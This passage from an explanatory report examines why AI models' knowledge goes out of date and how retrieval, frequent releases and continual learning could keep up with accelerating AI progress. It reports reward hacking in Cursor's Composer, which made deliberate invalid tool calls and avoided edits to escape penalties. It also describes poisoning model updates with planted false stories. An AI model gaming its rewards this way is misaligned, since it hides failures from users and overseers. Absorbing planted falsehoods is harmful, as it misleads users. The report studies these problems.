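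Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better than the editing methods. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, after which older knowledge began to degrade. Blending each new correction with the previous ones, at a weight of 0.25, kept the model stable through all 500,000 updates.

Retrieval had the best results overall, but responses took up to twice as long. It was almost perfect on the exact questions, as expected, since the researchers had stored those questions with their answers, and 79% accurate on reworded ones. It hardly helped with questions that needed two updated facts, and it found both facts only 10% of the time.

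The total overstates how fast the world changes because Wikidata's editors also fill gaps and correct old entries. One of the questions, for example, is who supervised the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám. A developer could ignore most of Wikidata's changes and still have many more to make than ROME can handle.

### A model updated every few hours

At least one company updates a model in public use several times a day. Cursor, the maker of BugBot, does this with its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. The company then runs automated tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

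In a comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These updates teach the model how to work with users, not what has happened in the world, though it may pick up some news indirectly. For example, if users keep rejecting code that calls a function a library has removed, the rewards will favor the replacement. Users' reactions to code won't teach the model about events unrelated to programming, such as the election of a new mayor of Paris.

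Cursor uses longer training to add broader knowledge. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company built Composer 2.5 by taking the open weights of another company's model, Kimi 2.5, pretraining it further on code, and then applying reinforcement learning.

Frequent updates also created problems. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the reward hadn't been corrected. Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring that rate, but a change that nobody measures could continue for many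 updates.

### Why developers update weights so rarely

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to changing a model's weights after release is "loss of certification", not the cost of computing. A released model builds up benchmark results, security reviews, customers' tests and sometimes outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. After even a small update, nobody can be sure that these findings still hold.

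Testing also limits how much frequent updates can achieve. Suppose a developer releases a new version every u months, and each one comes out p months after its training text ends. If people use every version evenly until the next, the average knowledge lag is

p + u/2.

The newest model's knowledge cutoff is 11 months old on average if the developer releases a model every year, five months after its cutoff. Monthly releases would reduce the average to 5.5 months but require twelve rounds of testing a year. Reducing it much further would also require a shorter delay between cutoff and release. Automated checks of a coding tool can finish in hours, but experts need longer to test whether they can get dangerous help from a general assistant.

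An update can change behavior that the developer meant to leave alone. After continual pretraining, a model has to go through post-training again, and the results vary. When Öncel and colleagues did this, the new knowledge survived fine-tuning on example answers, but further training on people's preferences erased part of the gain in Llama 3.1 8B and increased it in OLMo2-7B. Gemini 3 Flash picked up its disbelief about the date during post-training, so each repetition could introduce a new quirk. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* warns that models that keep learning would have serious implications for alignment work that assumes fixed weights.

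Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that if a model learned directly from conversations, malicious users could easily push it toward racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates.

False documents are a threat to any kind of update. Slocum and colleagues implanted true and false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes caught most of the false ones, but they missed every false event set after the cutoff and three of the five plausible ones set before it. An update consists mainly of recent claims, which the model's older knowledge can't contradict, so it is especially vulnerable to someone who plants a believable false story on enough websites. Replay wouldn't help, because the old text doesn't mention the event. The same story could mislead a model that searches the web, but a search service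 can remove a page from its index. Once the story is in the weights, the developer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the update without it.

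## What changes when the world speeds up

The constant-rate formula assumes that facts of one kind change at a constant pace throughout a model's knowledge lag. If the pace is rising, more changes happen in the last months of the lag than in the first, so the model misses more than it would have if the pace had stayed the same.

Suppose the pace of change doubles every T years. At time s after the cutoff, it is 2^(s/T) times the pace at the cutoff. Adding this up over a lag of L years gives

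missed change = ∫₀ᴸ 2^(s/T) ds = (T / ln 2) · (2^(L/T) − 1).

The result is in years' worth of change at the pace that held at the cutoff. If the pace stays constant, a model with a one-year lag misses one year's worth. If the pace doubles every year, T is 1 and the model misses 1/0.693, or about 1.4 years' worth. If it doubles every three months, T is 0.25, the pace is 16 times higher by the end of the year, and the model misses 0.25/0.693 × (16 − 1), or about 5.4 years' worth. Substituting this result for L in the constant-rate formula gives the share of facts that have drifted.

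The doubling times in the table are assumptions. The last column is for facts that would last four years on average at the old pace.

| Assumed doubling time | Missed in six months | Missed in one year | Four-year facts outdated after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 0.5 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 year | 0.6 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 2.2 | 42% |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 5.4 | 74% |

A developer who keeps the lag at one year falls further behind with each model. If the pace doubles yearly, the next year's model misses 2.9 years' worth of change at the original pace, and the one after that misses 5.8. To find out how far the lag has to shrink, count back from the day of use. If P is the pace on that day, as a multiple of the original pace, then

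missed change = P · (T / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−L/T)),

which is close to P × L when the lag is much shorter than the doubling time. Each doubling of the pace then requires half the lag. With yearly doubling, a developer who starts with a lag of 12 months and wants to miss no more than before needs a lag of 5 months a year later, then 2.3 months, then 1.1. The newest models of 2026 came out three to six months after their cutoffs, and their lag has grown since.

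### Prices that fall 13-fold a year

Prices are the easiest place to see what a fast pace does to remembered facts. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. A model that quotes the price it learned is therefore too high by a factor of

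13^(10/12) ≈ 8.5 after ten months, and 13^(18/12) ≈ 47 after eighteen.

Individual cases can be worse. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. An assistant relying on the first price would estimate $3,000 for 10,000 such questions, when the actual cost was about $4.

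The size of the error depends on what the user wants to buy. The price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so a model's price information goes out of date fastest for the best systems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Over ten months, those rates would produce 14-fold and 2.7-fold errors. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to AI's market costs. A reader's comment under their article adds that open-ended work also involves retries, checking and human approval, which probably don't get cheaper as fast.

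According to Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), prices have fallen 13-fold a year on average since 2023. That decline is fast but not accelerating. If that rate holds, a model with a ten-month lag will still be off by a factor of 8.5 next year, so its developer can keep the error from growing without shortening the lag.

A model that has learned how fast prices fall can also correct a price it remembers. Costs fell about 7-fold to 10-fold a year on the game puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold on the mathematics problems, so a price should fall by a factor of 5.1 to 11.6 over ten months. If the model divides the remembered price by 8.5, its estimate will be off by at most a factor of 1.7, provided the actual decline is within that range. The rate is therefore more useful to remember than the price, as long as the rate doesn't change.

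### When the rate changes too

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on code the models had not seen in training. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times faster.

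Claude Fable 5's training text ends in January 2026, just before the break. Extended ten months, the earlier line predicts a fall of 0.018. The later line predicts a fall of 0.13, which would have taken almost six years at the old pace. A model in Fable 5's position would therefore predict too small a fall, even if its training text included the figures up to its cutoff and it allowed for the time since.

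Loss measures only one ingredient of progress, though. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He attributes the progress OpenAI made in that period almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

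Broader measures have sped up less. Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the doubling time for that length fell from 7 months to about 3.5 months.

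| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year | 7.1 |
| Epoch's capabilities index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| METR's task length | doubles in 7 months | doubles in 3.5 months | 2 |

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. This may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting.

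### One jump or many

None of these measures shows that the pace keeps doubling. They fit a single jump at least as well, and the remedy depends on which is happening. If the pace jumps once to k times its old value, a model with a lag of L years and a cutoff just before the jump misses about as much change as used to happen in k × L years. A later model learns from text written after the jump, and its developer can get back to the original error by shortening the lag once, by a factor of k. If the pace keeps doubling, the developer has to keep shortening the lag to hold the error at that level.

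*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the break in OpenAI's loss was a one-off. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of research into use at once in its model of about March 2026, code-named Spud. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues similarly about capabilities. It says that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but that each company sped up only once, so the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as before.

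These arguments seem stronger than the case for steady doubling, because they link the dates of the breaks to things the companies are known to have done. But they only explain past changes, and too few models have been released since February to show how long the new pace will last. Another surprise is always possible, and a model can't learn about it from text written before it happens.

### A forecast from 1930

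Talkie is an extreme example of a model extrapolating from old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes some answers from the model, Talkie. Its answer about 2026 described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railroads, with steamships connecting London and New York in ten days, and predicted that "winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London." When asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away," though it also listed possible flashpoints between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia.

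The travel forecast is out of date even for 1930, when fast liners crossed the Atlantic in under a week and a few aircraft had already crossed it. Talkie's training text includes a lot of nineteenth-century writing, which may explain the ten-day figure. Newer models have the same weakness when they match old copies of Wikipedia better than recent ones.

Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, but Talkie's warning about China and Japan may have come from later text in its training data rather than from foresight. Levine and colleagues found that their filters had missed some later text, and the model can give details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

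They also measured, in bits per byte of text, how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events are to Talkie. Surprise rises after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a rise around the cutoff in several other models trained on historical text. Part of such a rise may be unrelated to the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests models of classical Chinese on yearly chronicles. It found that surprise at events after 1840 rose by 9%, relative to a modern model, even in a model whose training collection contained the chronicle being tested.

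Talkie kept abilities that don't depend on the date. Levine and colleagues compared it with a twin trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation. The two did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy. Talkie scored lower overall, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Given examples of Python programs, Talkie wrote a function to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding function to a minus. So a model with very old knowledge can use new material in its context, though in this test it managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples.

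No assistant in ordinary use has a 95-year lag like Talkie's. But if the pace of change doubled every three months for two years, an assistant with a two-year lag would miss about 92 years' worth of change at the old pace. Nobody has measured such a long run of doublings, and it may never happen.

### Old assumptions that fail together

Human forecasters have made Talkie's mistake when predicting AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation, reading comprehension and question answering, all of which were prominent by 2025. Erdil argues that people who extrapolate usually imagine a better version of current systems and miss abilities those systems lack altogether. He is writing about people, but a language model makes the same kind of forecast when it advises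 on AI from its training text.

Such forecasts combine several assumptions, and the errors multiply. Erdil goes through an economist's 2024 estimate of how much AI would add to output over ten years. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, 23% of those are worth automating, and a 15% cost saving on them raises productivity by 17.6%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that faster progress doubles the exposed share, the share worth automating and the cost saving. The result is then

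0.40 × 0.46 × 0.43 ≈ 7.9%,

or about ten times as much. A model that looked up only one of the three new figures would still be too low by a factor of four or five. It would have little reason to look up the others, because the old figures fit together and come from the same period. The small firm whose adviser assumes slow, unskilled attackers has this problem too.

### Where the remedies weaken

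Search can find only what someone has published. The break in OpenAI's loss came in February 2026, but the data were not published until November, so for about nine months no search agent could have found the figures. A search could have shown that new models were better, but not that pretraining had sped up sevenfold. Published pages also go out of date sooner. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the prices on a three-month-old page are 1.9 times too high, although most search engines would count the page as recent.

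A correct report can also look like a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, when OpenAI published its data, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that the test set was small. A model whose training text ends in 2025 would have more reason to suspect an error than Ord, who had the whole of 2026 to draw on. A model that also tends to treat late dates as fiction could dismiss the report altogether.

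Making models readier to believe surprising claims also makes them more likely to accept false ones. When progress is slow, a model can reject many false reports because they are implausible. That check is much less useful when true reports are just as surprising, so the model has to depend more on who published the claim and whether independent sources confirm it.

Updating a model's weights takes a minimum amount of time. The post by gw mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. Text that a developer collects before a four-month run is four months old when the run ends. If the pace of change doubles every three months, the model has by then missed about as much change as six and a half months would have brought at the old pace, and testing has not begun. Developers can add newer text toward the end of the run, but testing still adds a delay.

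Safety measures could lengthen that delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Waiting at a limit would slow the change that makes models outdated, but it could also delay the release of a finished model with newer knowledge than the one in use.

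### How the remedies could keep up

Faster releases help more when the world speeds up. At a steady pace, cutting the lag from twelve months to six halves the missed change. If the pace doubles every three months, the same cut reduces the missed change fivefold, from 5.4 years' worth to 1.1, measured at the pace on the cutoff date. In Epoch AI's data, six models in turn took the top place on the capabilities index between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of 42 days apart. However, a new release doesn't always have a newer cutoff, and each new leader makes the previous answer to "Which model is best?" wrong.

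Searching by default is probably the best response. Current prices are on public price lists, so a single lookup can remove a 47-fold error. An agent that always searches doesn't have to judge whether a fact has expired, which models do poorly. The main objection, that an agent can't afford to check everything, also gets weaker as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of a check fell 13-fold in a year, an agent could make 13 times as many checks for the same money. Over that year, the pace of change would double under the one-year assumption and grow 16-fold under the three-month one. The number of checks an agent could afford would therefore grow faster than the pace of change in every row of the table except the last.

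That comparison is generous, because fetching pages and waiting for them may not get cheaper as fast as answering test questions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a more cautious figure, a 4.6-fold increase in a year in the total capacity to run AI agents, which is still well above a yearly doubling. But more checks don't help with assumptions the agent never checks, or with facts nobody has published.

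AI can also shorten the time between an event and a readable account of it. On 5 December 2026, METR published a research note about why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend when two capability indexes don't. METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, published a summary at 07:01 the next morning, labeled as written by AI and reviewed by a person. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) kept METR's warning that this explanation is only a hypothesis. An agent searching in Swedish could find the news within a day. AI summaries could do harm if the model writing them has outdated assumptions, because those assumptions would appear on a page with today's date.

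Continual learning could shrink the lag to hours. Cursor's five-hour updates already do this for what a model can learn from its users' sessions. Results for general knowledge are less encouraging. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, cites earlier research in which continued pretraining recovered only part of the accuracy that models lost on later text. That research used older models, and developers may have better methods now. They would still have to test each update, which is harder to do quickly when the update changes more of the model's picture of the world.

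### What does not speed up

Faster progress in AI doesn't change the capital of France or the length of a governor's term. If 10 of a user's 100 questions are about four-year facts whose pace of change doubles every three months, and the other 90 are about things that don't change, about 7 answers will be outdated after a year, compared with 2 if the pace stayed constant. So for most people, most of the time, the rest of this section matters less than the table at its start might suggest. It matters a lot for someone deciding what to buy, study or defend on the basis of what AI can do.

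Facts about AI don't all change at the same rate either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, far more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. A model that raised every figure it remembered about AI by the same factor would get many of them wrong.

An AI adviser could also assume too much progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular extrapolations with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so the two don't measure quite the same thing, but an adviser that planned a company's staffing around the extrapolation would badly overestimate what AI can do.

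The change has been uneven since early 2025, when a model might have learned that most people can recognize an AI-generated picture and that AI can't yet replace a skilled office worker. The first belief now seems outdated, because Epoch AI found that American adults recognized images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The second still seemed true in November 2026, when Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees.
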